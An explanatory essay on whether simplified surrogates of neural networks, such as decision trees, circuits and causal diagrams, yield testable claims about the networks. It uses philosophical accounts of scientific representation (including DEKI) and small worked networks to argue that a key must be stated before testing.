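# Whether simplified surrogate models of neural networks support testable hypotheses about the networks

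## What a surrogate model of a neural network is

A surrogate model of a neural network is a simpler model that researchers study in place of the network to draw conclusions about it. The network is called the target. A surrogate can be a decision tree, a projection of the network's internal states onto a few dimensions, or a diagram of the algorithm that the network may be running. *Learning from learning machines* (2021), a paper on the use of AI in the sciences, defines a surrogate as "a model of a model".

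Researchers need surrogates because nobody writes a network's method by hand. Developers design the training process and usually do not know the mechanism by which the resulting network performs its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its review of the field that tries to recover such mechanisms. One of its examples is a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2). The network used a Fourier transform, which recasts numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

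### What a network computes

The basic part of a network is a unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) writes this as

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of σ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number that a unit produces on a given input is its activation; the activation of a whole layer is a list of such numbers. Training sets the weights. A program measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, works out which way a small change in each weight would reduce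 the error, makes the change, and repeats. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input.

One network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in a middle layer and one output. The first middle unit computes σ(x₁ − x₂), the second computes σ(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. On the inputs 5 and 3, the middle activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. On 3 and 5, they are 0 and 2, and the output is again 2. The network computes the absolute difference between its two inputs.

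Large networks differ from this one in size and wiring, but they still compute by step-by-step arithmetic. An experimenter who has the weights can therefore stop the calculation after any layer, read the numbers, overwrite some of them, and let the calculation continue. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers can record every weight and activation, and attributes the difficulty to networks' complexity rather than their opacity. Neuroscientists, by contrast, face technical and ethical limits on observing and manipulating brains, and the neurons they study may fire differently in two identical experiments (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). In an artificial network, an experimenter can observe all the units at once under any condition (*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial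 Neural Networks*, 2022).

Overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the network run is an intervention. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the small network, on the inputs 5 and 3, setting the first middle unit to zero changes the output from 2 to 0, while setting the second to zero changes nothing. In patching, the experimenter copies an activation from a run on a different input. The first middle unit's activation is 6 on the inputs 9 and 3, and copying it into the run on 5 and 3 produces an output of 6. Steering pushes activations in some direction to shift the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these as ways researchers infer what an internal component does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*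 (2024) mentions the cruder edits of deleting or swapping whole layers.

The data are exact and the experiments repeatable, but a complete record of a large network's activations is about as hard to interpret as the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will, but would still want a theory of the weather.

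### The kinds of surrogate

Some surrogates can be built from only the network's inputs and outputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe them as interpretable models that "copy" the behaviour of the original. The researcher runs the network on many inputs and trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce its predictions. Suppose a bank's network scores loan applications, and a tree with two questions, about income and missed payments, gives the same verdict as the network on 95 out of 100 applications. The tree's output fidelity on those 100 applications is 95%. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) distinguishes global surrogates, which cover a whole dataset, from local ones, which cover only the neighbourhood of one input. The popular method LIME builds a local surrogate by fitting a simple model to data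 close to the case that needs explaining.

Researchers can also make a surrogate by simplifying parts of the network itself. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict which bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket and nested up to ten deep. A transformer determines which earlier positions in a text matter to the present one by comparing a list of numbers at the present position (the query) with a list at each earlier position (the keys). Friedman and colleagues either projected the keys and queries onto a few directions that capture most of their variation, or sorted them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the network with these simplified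 versions. When the keys and queries were projected onto only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training.

A circuit is another kind of reduced copy. The researcher picks out a subset of the network's components and connections and proposes that it carries out some behaviour. Researchers often test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much the outputs change.

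To build a replacement model, researchers swap some of a network's components for more readable ones trained to imitate the originals. For example, they might replace one layer of a language model with a substitute in which only a few units are active on any given input, and leave the other layers unchanged.

A surrogate can also be a small causal diagram of the algorithm the network is thought to use. For the network that computes the gap between two numbers, the diagram could have a box for "larger number" and a box for "smaller number", with arrows from both to a box for "difference". It shows how changing one value would affect the result. If the larger number were 9 instead of 5, and the smaller number were still 3, the difference would be 6. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the network as a causal model too, with activations as its variables and the steps of the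 computation as its arrows, so the network has the same form as the diagram but far more variables.

Finally, the surrogate can be another network. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models private, so outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs and cannot ablate anything. They may instead find, for example, a circuit in an open model and propose that the closed one works the same way. The open model need not be simple, only easier to investigate. Similar performance is weak evidence for this inference. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that models with nearly identical predictive performance often rely on different features or structures, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

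According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, all of these surrogates are meant to answer some set of questions about the network. The researcher chooses the questions, the admissible forms of surrogate, and the measure of error. A surrogate can answer one set of questions well and be unable to answer another. The loan tree, for example, can be used to predict what the network will output for a given applicant, but not what it would output if a particular unit were set to zero, because no part of the tree corresponds to that unit.

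### Surrogate, behaviour and mechanism

Findings about surrogates tend to slide into findings about networks, and the slide is easy to miss because the wording hardly changes. Take again the network that computes the gap between two numbers, and the diagram with boxes for the larger and the smaller number. A researcher could assert any of the following:

- About the surrogate: the diagram picks out the larger number and subtracts the smaller one from it.
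- About the target's behaviour: given any two numbers, the network outputs the gap between them.
- About how the target produces that behaviour: the network picks out the larger number and subtracts the smaller one from it.

Anyone can verify the sentence about the surrogate by looking at the diagram. Trying out inputs supports the sentence about behaviour, and the diagram and network agree on every pair of numbers. The sentence about mechanism is still false, at least on its plainest reading. The middle activations are 2 and 0 for both the inputs 5 and 3 and the inputs 12 and 10, so the middle layer does not contain the larger number. Ablation is also evidence against the diagram. If the network subtracted the smaller number in a separate step, removing that number on the inputs 5 and 3 should leave an output of 5, but ablating a middle unit gives 0 or 2, depending on the unit.

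The diagram would look the same however the network worked, so inspecting it could not have revealed this. For the same reason, evidence about a surrogate does not yet establish the network's mechanism.

*Learning from learning machines* distinguishes matching a response from matching the mechanism behind it. Williams and colleagues cite the common view that many algorithms can perform a given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own on a stated range of inputs. The second standard is demanding, and a diagram with three boxes does not specify activations for most layers of a large network. Williams and colleagues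 would be more lenient. They question whether a network has a single true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They also warn against dismissing behaviour as evidence about mechanism, since the pattern of a network's failures in unusual cases can be characteristic of a particular algorithm. That seems right, but researchers have to look for such cases, because a high score on ordinary inputs does not supply them.

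A surrogate can fail to predict even the network's behaviour. The four-dimensional copy that Friedman and colleagues made deviated considerably from the original network on strings with unfamiliar bracket patterns, although the original handled those strings almost perfectly.

Examining a network's activations does not by itself show what the network computes either. Many researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but the rest of the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the field's standard failures, in which researchers find that a concept is readable from the activations and report that the network computes it.

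### The network and the world it was trained on

A trained network is often itself a model of whatever its training data describe, such as skin cancer or exam results. A surrogate for the network can therefore serve as a model of either the network or that subject, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other.

*Learning from learning machines* gives an example that uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, instead of a neural network. The forest learns to predict the areas of rectangles from the lengths of their sides. A researcher might extract the surrogate "area equals one side times the other", which is true of every rectangle. But a forest's predictions level off outside the range of its training data. If no side in the data was longer than 10, the forest will never predict an area above 100, even for a 20-by-20 rectangle with an area of 400. The surrogate therefore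 badly mispredicts the forest's output for large rectangles, even though it gives their correct areas.

A surrogate can also describe a network accurately while being wrong about the world. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A surrogate that predicts "fish" whenever an image contains fingers would describe such a model well, even though the rule is wrong about fish.

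Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, find that scientists often leave it unclear whether they are describing a model or the phenomenon it was trained on. They fit a straight line to the grades of a group of students and find that the expected mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese. This slope describes the students, provided that the line fits well. If they had instead trained a network on the grades and fitted the line to its predictions, the slope would describe the network, and it would describe the students only to the extent that the network represented them accurately. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, separates two steps in interpreting a network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. An interpretability method first translates the network's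 weights into features that a person can understand, and a further interpretation then connects those features to actual moles. A hypothesis about the network depends on the first step, and whether dermatologists should believe the features is a separate question.

Even if the diagram of larger and smaller numbers is read as a claim about the network, the ablations don't conclusively refute it. The first middle unit is active exactly when the first number is the larger, so a defender could argue that the two middle units together do, in a sense, pick out the larger number. Whether the ablations count against the diagram depends on which activations the box for "larger number" stands for, and the diagram doesn't specify them. A researcher must specify which activations the parts of a surrogate stand for before an experiment on the network could refute a finding about the surrogate.

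## How a model can yield hypotheses about something else

Philosophers of science call whatever a model is about its target. They have studied the gap between a finding about a model and a claim about its target in older kinds of model, from scale models of ships to equations for animal populations.

*Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (Swoyer, 1991) introduced the usual term for reasoning about a representation in order to draw conclusions about the thing it represents, "surrogative reasoning". *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (Contessa, 2007) illustrates it with a map of the London Underground. A passenger can use the map to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park, even though printed paper has little in common with tunnels and trains. The Underground's logo also stands for the network, but a passenger can't use it to plan a journey.

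Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe a shipbuilder who has to choose a new engine for an ocean liner. The shipbuilder tows a scale model through a tank and measures the resistance it meets. The result is a fact about the model. To learn how powerful the engine must be, the shipbuilder has to use fluid mechanics to translate that result into a claim about the full-sized ship.

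In the other example, a film's stunt planner wants a car to jump across Tower Bridge while the bridge is half open. The planner imagines a perfect sphere rolling up one of two facing ramps in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force. The slowest speed at which the sphere clears the gap is

v = √( g l (1 − cos θ) / sin 2θ )

where l is the length of the bridge, θ is the angle of its raised halves and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Raising the halves opens a gap of l(1 − cos θ), and a sphere that leaves the ramp at speed v returns to its starting height after a distance of v² sin 2θ / g. Setting these equal gives the formula. For a bridge 60 metres long, raised to 30 degrees, the gap is about 8 metres and the speed about 9.5 metres per second. All of this is true of the sphere. That a real car would land safely at that speed is a further claim, and the driver's life depends on it.

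The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, last revised 2026) holds that any acceptable account of scientific representation must explain surrogative reasoning, which is how reasoning about a model can produce hypotheses about its target. An account must also allow for misrepresentation and give representation a direction, since a photograph of cracks in a wing represents the wing but not the reverse.

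The simplest account of representation does not explain how a model can yield hypotheses about its target. The philosophers Callender and Cohen hold that a model represents whatever someone stipulates that it represents, so a diner can make the salt shaker represent Madagascar by saying so. But the diner learns nothing about Madagascar from the shaker. The shaker's place on the table supports an inference only if the diner adds a rule for reading the table as a map, such as that the pepper mill is Mozambique and right means east. Callender and Cohen reply that a representation's usefulness is a practical matter, separate from whether it represents. Even if they are right, we still need an explanation of what makes some representations useful for learning about their targets.

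### Similarity and shared structure

On one old view, a model represents its target by being similar to it. If the two share the relevant properties, what a researcher discovers about those properties in the model also holds for the target. A model ship would then be informative about a liner because their hulls have the same shape.

Nelson Goodman objected that similarity and representation have different logical properties. If a portrait is similar to its sitter, the sitter is equally similar to the portrait, and everything is similar to itself, but sitters don't represent their portraits and most things don't represent themselves. Similarity is also too common to explain representation, because any two objects are alike in some respect. Counting only relevant respects doesn't solve the problem. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill.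 The trail resembles Churchill in the respects relevant to a picture, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him.

The most serious problem for the account is that it leaves no room for misrepresentation. If a model represents its target only when the two are similar in the relevant respects, then a model that gets those respects wrong does not represent the target at all.

Ronald Giere replied by adding the scientist to the account. A scientist uses the model to represent the target by proposing a "theoretical hypothesis", a claim that the two are similar in stated respects and to a stated degree. The hypothesis may be false, in which case the model misrepresents the target. Direction is no longer a problem either, because the scientist uses the model to represent the target and not the reverse. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, similarity no longer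 explains why the model is a representation. The scientist's act makes it one, and similarity is only one of the things a scientist might claim. Giere's version is better suited to testing because it contains a claim that is separate from the model and can turn out to be false.

Structural accounts replace loose similarity with a mathematical relation. A structure is a set of objects, of any kind, with relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the other. Three people in a queue and three floors of a building are isomorphic if "ahead of" is matched with "above". Swoyer's own account is structural because it makes representation depend on a structure shared by the representation and its subject. Structural accounts are attractive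 because the mapping converts truths about the model into claims about the target, and also explains why mathematics is so useful in science.

Most of the objections to similarity also apply to isomorphism. Isomorphism is symmetric too, and a model that gets its target's structure wrong is not isomorphic to it. Structure also can't determine what a model is about, because a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit have the same mathematical structure. Defenders have proposed looser mappings, some of which allow a model to omit features of its target, but it is less clear that they allow it to distort them. Others have added a scientist who proposes the mapping as a hypothesis, with the same result as for similarity.

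Structural accounts face a particular difficulty, because an isomorphism holds between two structures and a population of rabbits is not a set-theoretic structure. Someone first has to describe the rabbits as objects with relations between them, and can do so in more than one way. Patrick Suppes proposed that the model should match a structure built from data about the target. Critics answer that scientists want to represent the rabbits themselves, not only the data about them.

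### Starting from inference

Mauricio Suárez took the inferences that users draw from a model as basic, rather than asking what relation between model and target permits them. On his account, a model represents a target only if its "representational force" points to the target, meaning that it leads competent users to consider that target, and the model allows competent, informed users to draw specific inferences about it. The account easily accommodates misrepresentation because the inferences need not be true.

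Suárez deliberately offers no further explanation. He compares his view to deflationary theories of truth, which deny that "true" picks out a deep property that needs analysis. Contessa objects that this view makes drawing inferences from models as mysterious as "soothsaying", and that Suárez gives no good reason for ruling out a fuller explanation in advance.

Contessa's explanation is that users interpret the model. A passenger takes the London Underground map as a whole to denote the network, each labelled circle or tab to denote one station, and being joined by a light blue line to denote being connected by Victoria Line trains. This interpretation gives the passenger rules of inference. From a circle labelled "Holborn", the passenger may infer that a station called Holborn exists, and from a coloured line joining Holborn to Bethnal Green, that a direct train runs between them.

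In Contessa's terms, an inference from model to target is valid if it follows these rules, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. On a map from the 1930s, no line joins Euston to Oxford Circus, so a passenger may validly infer that no direct train runs between them. The inference is unsound today because the Victoria Line now connects them. A false conclusion counts against a model only if the inference to it was valid. If a tourist concludes from a current map that Victoria Line trains are painted light blue, and they turn out to be another colour, the mistake does not count against the map, because no rule connects the colour of the ink with the colour of the paint.

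On Contessa's account, a model can represent something even if it does so entirely falsely. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, electrons orbit a small, positively charged nucleus. Someone could decide that the electron stands for a hockey puck and the nucleus for the frozen pond it slides on, and then validly infer from the model that the puck is negatively charged and travels in circles around the ice. Contessa accepts that the model would then represent the puck.

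Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, require more. On their view, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently for predators and prey:

rate of change of prey = ax − bxy

rate of change of predators = cxy − my

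Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate a and fall victim to predators at a rate set by b, while c governs how fast the predators multiply by eating them and m is the rate at which predators die or leave. As bare mathematics, the equations imply nothing about animals. Khalifa and colleagues list five things that scientists must secure before a conclusion about animals is justified:

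- Relevance: the interpreted model can answer the questions that the inquiry is asking.
- Characterization: there are good scientific grounds for reading the symbols in this way. Ecologists disputed whether ax could be population growth, since it would let the prey multiply without limit.
- Measurement: where the question calls for numbers, scientists have obtained them by a defensible method. For Canadian lynx, ecologists used the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts, which show a ten-year cycle.
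- Derivation: the result really does follow from the model.
- No defeaters: nothing else that scientists know refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it.

A derivation can yield a result that nobody deliberately built into the equations. The prey population x and the predator population y both stay constant when x = m/c and y = a/b. If a poison kills both species at an extra rate e, the prey's growth rate drops to a − e and the predators' loss rate rises to m + e, so the balance moves to x = (m + e)/c and y = (a − e)/b. There are now more prey and fewer predators, although the poison kills both. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, cites this result, known as the Volterra property, as an example of a useful prediction suggested by a model.

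Critics of such accounts suspect that they still rely on representation. They argue that reading x as the rabbit population already amounts to saying that x represents rabbits. Khalifa and colleagues answer that this step connects a symbol to some words, and that any account of models may assume that words refer to things. In their view, a scientist who says "the model represents the lynx" is endorsing a set of inferences from the equations to the animals, not reporting a special relation between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the success of this defence as an open question.

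### The DEKI account

The account that Nguyen and Frigg favour takes its name from the initials of its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. It defines a model M as an object X together with an interpretation I, which makes the object a representation of a certain kind, Z. A portrait of a unicorn is a unicorn-representation in this sense, even though there are no unicorns for it to be a portrait of. The model M then represents a target T as Z if and only if:

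1. M denotes T.
2. M exemplifies properties P₁, …, Pₙ, which belong to kind Z.
3. M comes with a key K, which associates P₁, …, Pₙ with properties Q₁, …, Qₘ (possibly the same ones).
4. M imputes at least one of Q₁, …, Qₘ to T.

Denotation is the relation between a name and its bearer. An object exemplifies a property only if it both has the property and refers to it. Sartori gives the example of a swatch in a curtain shop. The swatch may have crossed the sea by boat, but it exemplifies only features such as its colour and fabric. Imputation means ascribing a property to the target, correctly or incorrectly. The definition is worded as if the model imputes properties, but the model's users do this.

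Nguyen and Frigg apply the account to the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks built to model an economy with flowing water. The object X is the plumbing. The interpretation I pairs water with money and tanks with sectors of an economy, and fixes how much money a litre stands for. This makes the machine an economy-representation even if nobody has a particular country in mind.

Suppose an economist uses the machine to learn about Britain, with a litre of water standing for a billion pounds. The machine then denotes the British economy. The economist opens a valve, and the water in one tank rises by two litres over the next three minutes. Under the interpretation, the machine exemplifies a property of a model economy, in which one sector gains two billion pounds in three minutes. No real economy changes that fast, so the economist needs a key. If a minute in the machine corresponds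 to a year in Britain, the property to impute is a gain of two billion pounds over three years. The economist imputes it by claiming that the policy change represented by opening the valve would have this effect in Britain. Anyone with the relevant figures could then check whether it did.

Under the interpretation, water in the model counts as money. The key then translates a fact about the model's economy into a claim about Britain's. Keys are most useful where a model distorts its target. The London Tube map's key translates colours into train lines, and litmus paper needs a key that translates colours into levels of acidity. Colours don't resemble acidity in any interesting way, so on this account a model need not be similar to its target. If no translation is needed, the key maps each property to itself.

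Khalifa and colleagues think DEKI has its priorities backwards, because scientists say that part of a model denotes something only to express that the model supports inferences about it. Millson and Risjord also argue that DEKI cannot tell justified inferences from unjustified ones. Sartori separates two questions that this criticism conflates, namely whether a user has read the model correctly and whether the target has the imputed property. The first depends on the key and the assumptions behind the model. The second depends on the world, and the grounds for believing that the target has the property must come at least partly from outside the model, for example from direct checks or well-confirmed theories. This separation seems fair, because an account of representation can identify what a scientist is claiming without also supplying the evidence for it.

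The four conditions do not, however, stop the economist from changing the key to fit the result. Suppose the gain in Britain takes nine years to appear, and the economist then announces that a minute in the machine had always meant three years. If that is allowed, no delay could count against the machine. Sartori says keys are not ad hoc, because scientists develop them in light of what they already know. For a test to have any force, the economist must also settle on the key before seeing the result.

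### Representing a target and being wrong about it

A model can meet all four DEKI conditions even if the target lacks the properties that users impute to it. Sartori adds, as a further condition for accurate representation, that the target must have those properties. For example, a treasure map with its cross in the wrong place is still a map of the island, but someone who reads it correctly will dig in the wrong spot.

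Nguyen and Frigg make the same point with the bridge. Suppose the planner mismeasured the angle, and it is 60 degrees rather than the 30 in the model. The gap is then 30 metres wide, and clearing it takes a little over 18 metres per second. A driver who trusts the model's figure of 9.5 will fall into the Thames. The model is inaccurate, but it still represents that bridge, so the planner who relied on it was wrong about the bridge.

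A model can yield testable hypotheses about a target only if it can represent the target and still be wrong about it. If a model could represent a target only by being right about it, then whenever an experiment contradicted one of the model's claims, scientists would have to conclude that the model had never been about that target, and no result could show that the model was wrong about it.

An experiment refuted J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, in which positive charge filled the whole atom evenly and electrons were embedded in it. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged alpha particles at gold foil 0.00004 centimetres thick, and about one in 20,000 came out at an average angle of 90 degrees. Contessa explains that the foil was some 400 atoms thick, and that even if all 400 had happened to push a particle in the same direction, atoms like Thomson's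 would have turned it only very slightly. Scientists could validly infer from a model of the experiment with such atoms in the foil that these large deflections would never occur. They did occur, so the inference was unsound and Thomson's model misrepresented the gold atom. Rutherford's model, which packed the positive charge into a small nucleus, predicted large deflections.

A model can also be wrong in part. Contessa calls a representation completely faithful if every valid inference from it is sound, and partially faithful if only some are. A completely faithful representation can leave things out, so the current Underground map can be completely faithful without showing the insides of stations. Someone who knows the network's history can still make good use of the 1930s map, as long as they don't infer from a missing line that no direct train runs.

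Whether a model that is wrong in every respect still represents its target is more controversial. Contessa holds that it does. Khalifa and colleagues would say that a model represents its target for a given inquiry only if it supports some justified inferences relevant to that inquiry. Contessa's usage is better suited to describing tests, because a claim that fails a test is still a claim about the target. The five requirements of Khalifa and colleagues are useful earlier, for deciding whether a claim is worth testing. For example, the hockey-puck model yields definite claims about the puck, but nobody has a reason to spend money checking the puck's charge.

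### Models without a definite target

Philosophers known as artefactualists think this attention to targets is misplaced. They regard models primarily as tools that people build and manipulate for particular purposes. Tarja Knuuttila, whose criticisms Sartori discusses at length, wants to loosen "the representational bind", the idea that models give knowledge because they represent their targets more or less accurately.

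One of Knuuttila's examples comes from economics. Milton Friedman and colleagues had models in which monetary policy and inflation moved in characteristic cycles, and Friedman drew causal conclusions about the two. In 1970 James Tobin built a model on very different, "ultra-Keynesian" assumptions and obtained the same cycles, so the cycles alone could not establish Friedman's conclusions. Knuuttila finds it hard to say which real economy Tobin's model represented, but the model was valuable because it showed that the cycles could arise under other assumptions.

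Sartori's main reply is that DEKI never required all models to represent something. DEKI counts an interpreted object that exemplifies properties as a model, even if no one uses it to denote a target or impute anything to one. Tobin's model exemplified the fact that certain cycles follow from Keynesian assumptions, and economists could learn this from the model alone.

He also suggests that the right key could make Tobin's model a representation after all, by translating "this happens in the model" into "this could happen in a real economy". This would also explain how Tobin could be arguing with Friedman, since both would be making claims about the same economies. But the translation makes the claim much weaker, because evidence that the American economy did not work in Tobin's way would not refute the claim that an economy could. The weaker claim was enough for Tobin, whose aim was to undermine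 an inference from a pattern to a cause, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know how a particular economy works.

Knuuttila and another artefactualist, Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira, raise a deeper objection to the representationalist view that models are valuable because they represent. They argue that if bad models also represent, representation cannot be what makes good models succeed, and the concept seems to explain nothing. Sartori grants that representation does not guarantee success. He argues that the concept still helps to explain it, because a successful model needs a good interpretation, a suitable key and a properly chosen target, and must draw its users' attention to the right properties.

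The artefactualists are right that success needs a further explanation and that a model can be instructive without a target. But a hypothesis about a particular system needs a target, as Sartori's discussion of design models helps to show. Engineers can learn from a blueprint for an unbuilt bridge which materials and shapes would serve their purpose, even though the blueprint denotes no bridge. Once the bridge is built, they can use the same blueprint to represent it, and measurements of the bridge can then prove them wrong.

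## Why properties must be imputed to the network

Researchers who use a surrogate of a neural network rarely have trouble with denotation, because they can simply declare that the tree stands for the bank's loan network. Exemplification takes slightly more care, because a surrogate has many properties that nobody means to learn from. The loan tree exemplifies its questions and verdicts for the bank, but not the disk space it takes up. Researchers can much more easily leave the key and the imputation unstated.

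Nguyen and Frigg describe the key as a blank that a model's users must fill, and their example of the ship shows how much the users' choice affects the result. Suppose the shipbuilder tows a 1:100 scale model to find out how much resistance the full-sized ship will meet from making waves. William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer, found that the model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship only when it moves at one-tenth of the ship's speed (the square root of 1/100). At those speeds, the two wave resistances are in the same ratio as the amounts of water that the hulls displace. The ship is 100 times as long, wide and deep as the model, so it displaces a million times as much water. If the model meets a wave resistance of 0.1 newtons, Froude's key gives 100,000 newtons for the ship, while a naive key that multiplies the same measurement by 100 wrongly gives 10.

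Researchers who study networks have no equivalent of Froude's rules, and their vocabulary makes it hard to notice when a key is missing. Williams and colleagues point out that the word "feature" sometimes refers to something inside a network, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item a vehicle and the property it stands for its content. "The network has a feature for the larger number" specifies a content but no vehicle, so an experimenter trying to change that feature from 5 to 9 would not know which activations to overwrite.

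No measurement on the network can count against the surrogate until a researcher imputes a property to the network by saying what a property of the surrogate stands for. Measurements establish facts about the network, such as "this unit's activation was 2" or "the output fell to 0". The statement "the box for the larger number contains 5" is about a diagram, so no such fact can contradict it. Even comparing outputs requires assuming that the tree's "reject" stands for the network's "reject", which is so obvious that nobody bothers to state it.

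### Four conditions for a testable claim

A claim about a network can satisfy DEKI even if no experiment could test it. Four conditions outside DEKI follow from considering how a test could fail to be a real test.

1. The target is fixed. The researcher names the trained network and, where it matters, the layer, the position in the text and the range of inputs. Otherwise, when a prediction fails on one version of a network, its defender can say that it was meant for another.
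2. The researcher states the key beforehand. Otherwise the researcher could change it to fit the result, like the economist with the water machine.
3. An experimenter can measure the imputed property on the network without relying on the surrogate. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer contains the larger of two numbers, and checks this by feeding the layer's activations into the surrogate and reading off the box for the larger number. The box would show some number whatever the layer contained.
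4. Some possible result would refute the claim. "The output depends in some way on the middle layer" fails this condition for any network in which everything passes through the middle layer and the output varies at all.

An imprecise claim can still meet the last condition. Nguyen and Frigg allow a key to yield either an exact figure for a ship's resistance at 10 knots, such as 116,570 newtons, or a range, such as 90,000 to 120,000 newtons. The range is harder to refute, but a measurement of 150,000 newtons would refute it.

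Even if every claim is refutable, it matters when the researcher states the key. A researcher who is free to choose a new key after every failure can make a long series of claims, most of them refuted, without ever giving up the surrogate.

### Two networks and one surrogate

The effect of the key is easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. Take two networks, each with one input x, which is either 0 or 1, and two units in a middle layer, h₁ and h₂. In both networks each middle unit simply copies the input, so h₁ = h₂ = x. They differ only in how they compute the output:

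Network A: output = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

Network B: output = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

On input 0, A computes max(0, −1) and B computes min(1, 0), which both equal 0. On input 1, A computes max(0, 1) and B computes min(1, 2), which both equal 1. Each network therefore outputs x. The surrogate has a single unit, g = x, which is also its output. Its output fidelity is 100% for both networks on 0 and 1, the only possible inputs.

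Whether the surrogate correctly describes the inside of either network depends on what g stands for. Suppose a researcher says that g stands for h₁. Setting g in the surrogate makes the output equal g, so the researcher is claiming that setting h₁ in the network makes the output equal h₁. On input 1, setting h₁ to 0 should therefore give 0. Since h₂ is still 1, A outputs max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, as predicted, but B outputs min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. On input 0, setting h₁ to 1 should give 1. Now h₂ is 0, so B outputs 1, as predicted, but A outputs 0.

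Suppose instead that g stands for both units, so that setting g to a value corresponds to setting h₁ and h₂ to that value at once. The surrogate's predictions are then correct for both networks every time.

| g stands for | Input | Intervention | Prediction | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | set h₁ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
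| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | set both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The surrogate and the networks are the same in all four rows. When the surrogate is keyed to h₁, it makes one true and one false prediction about each network. When it is keyed to both units, all its predictions are true, but they do not distinguish the networks. A needs both units to be 1 and B needs only one, so the networks differ only when the units have different values, and the surrogate keyed to both units makes no prediction for those cases.

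A stronger key could yield a testable claim about the networks. If g stood for the average of h₁ and h₂, then setting h₁ to 0 on input 1 would make g 0.5, and the surrogate would output 0.5. With the same change, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, so the claim that the network would also output 0.5 is false of both.

A researcher who finds that the key to h₁ fails might reasonably try the key to both units instead. That is a new, weaker hypothesis that needs its own test. Reporting only that "the surrogate was confirmed" would be a mistake, since a reader could take this to mean that h₁ controls the output.

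### Known falsehoods in a surrogate

Both networks have a second middle unit that the surrogate lacks, and its users know this. Such deliberate distortions are called idealisations, and nearly all models contain some. The stunt planner's model of the bridge represents the car as a perfect sphere in a vacuum, but the key carries over only the speed to the car, not the shape.

Surrogates of language models have their own idealisations. Some leave out whole parts of the network. Others hold its attention fixed. They take the weights given to earlier positions in the text from one recorded run and keep them constant, although an intervention could change them in the real network.

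A researcher can legitimately leave a known falsehood out of the key if they do so before the test and have some reason to think it makes little difference to the property being imputed. The planner's jump lasts about a second, and air resistance hardly slows a heavy car in that time, so assuming a vacuum makes little difference. Treating the car as a sphere matters more, because a car's front wheels leave the ramp before its rear wheels do and its nose begins to drop, which cannot happen to a sphere. The model may therefore be good enough to predict that the car will clear the gap, but useless for predicting that it will land on its wheels.

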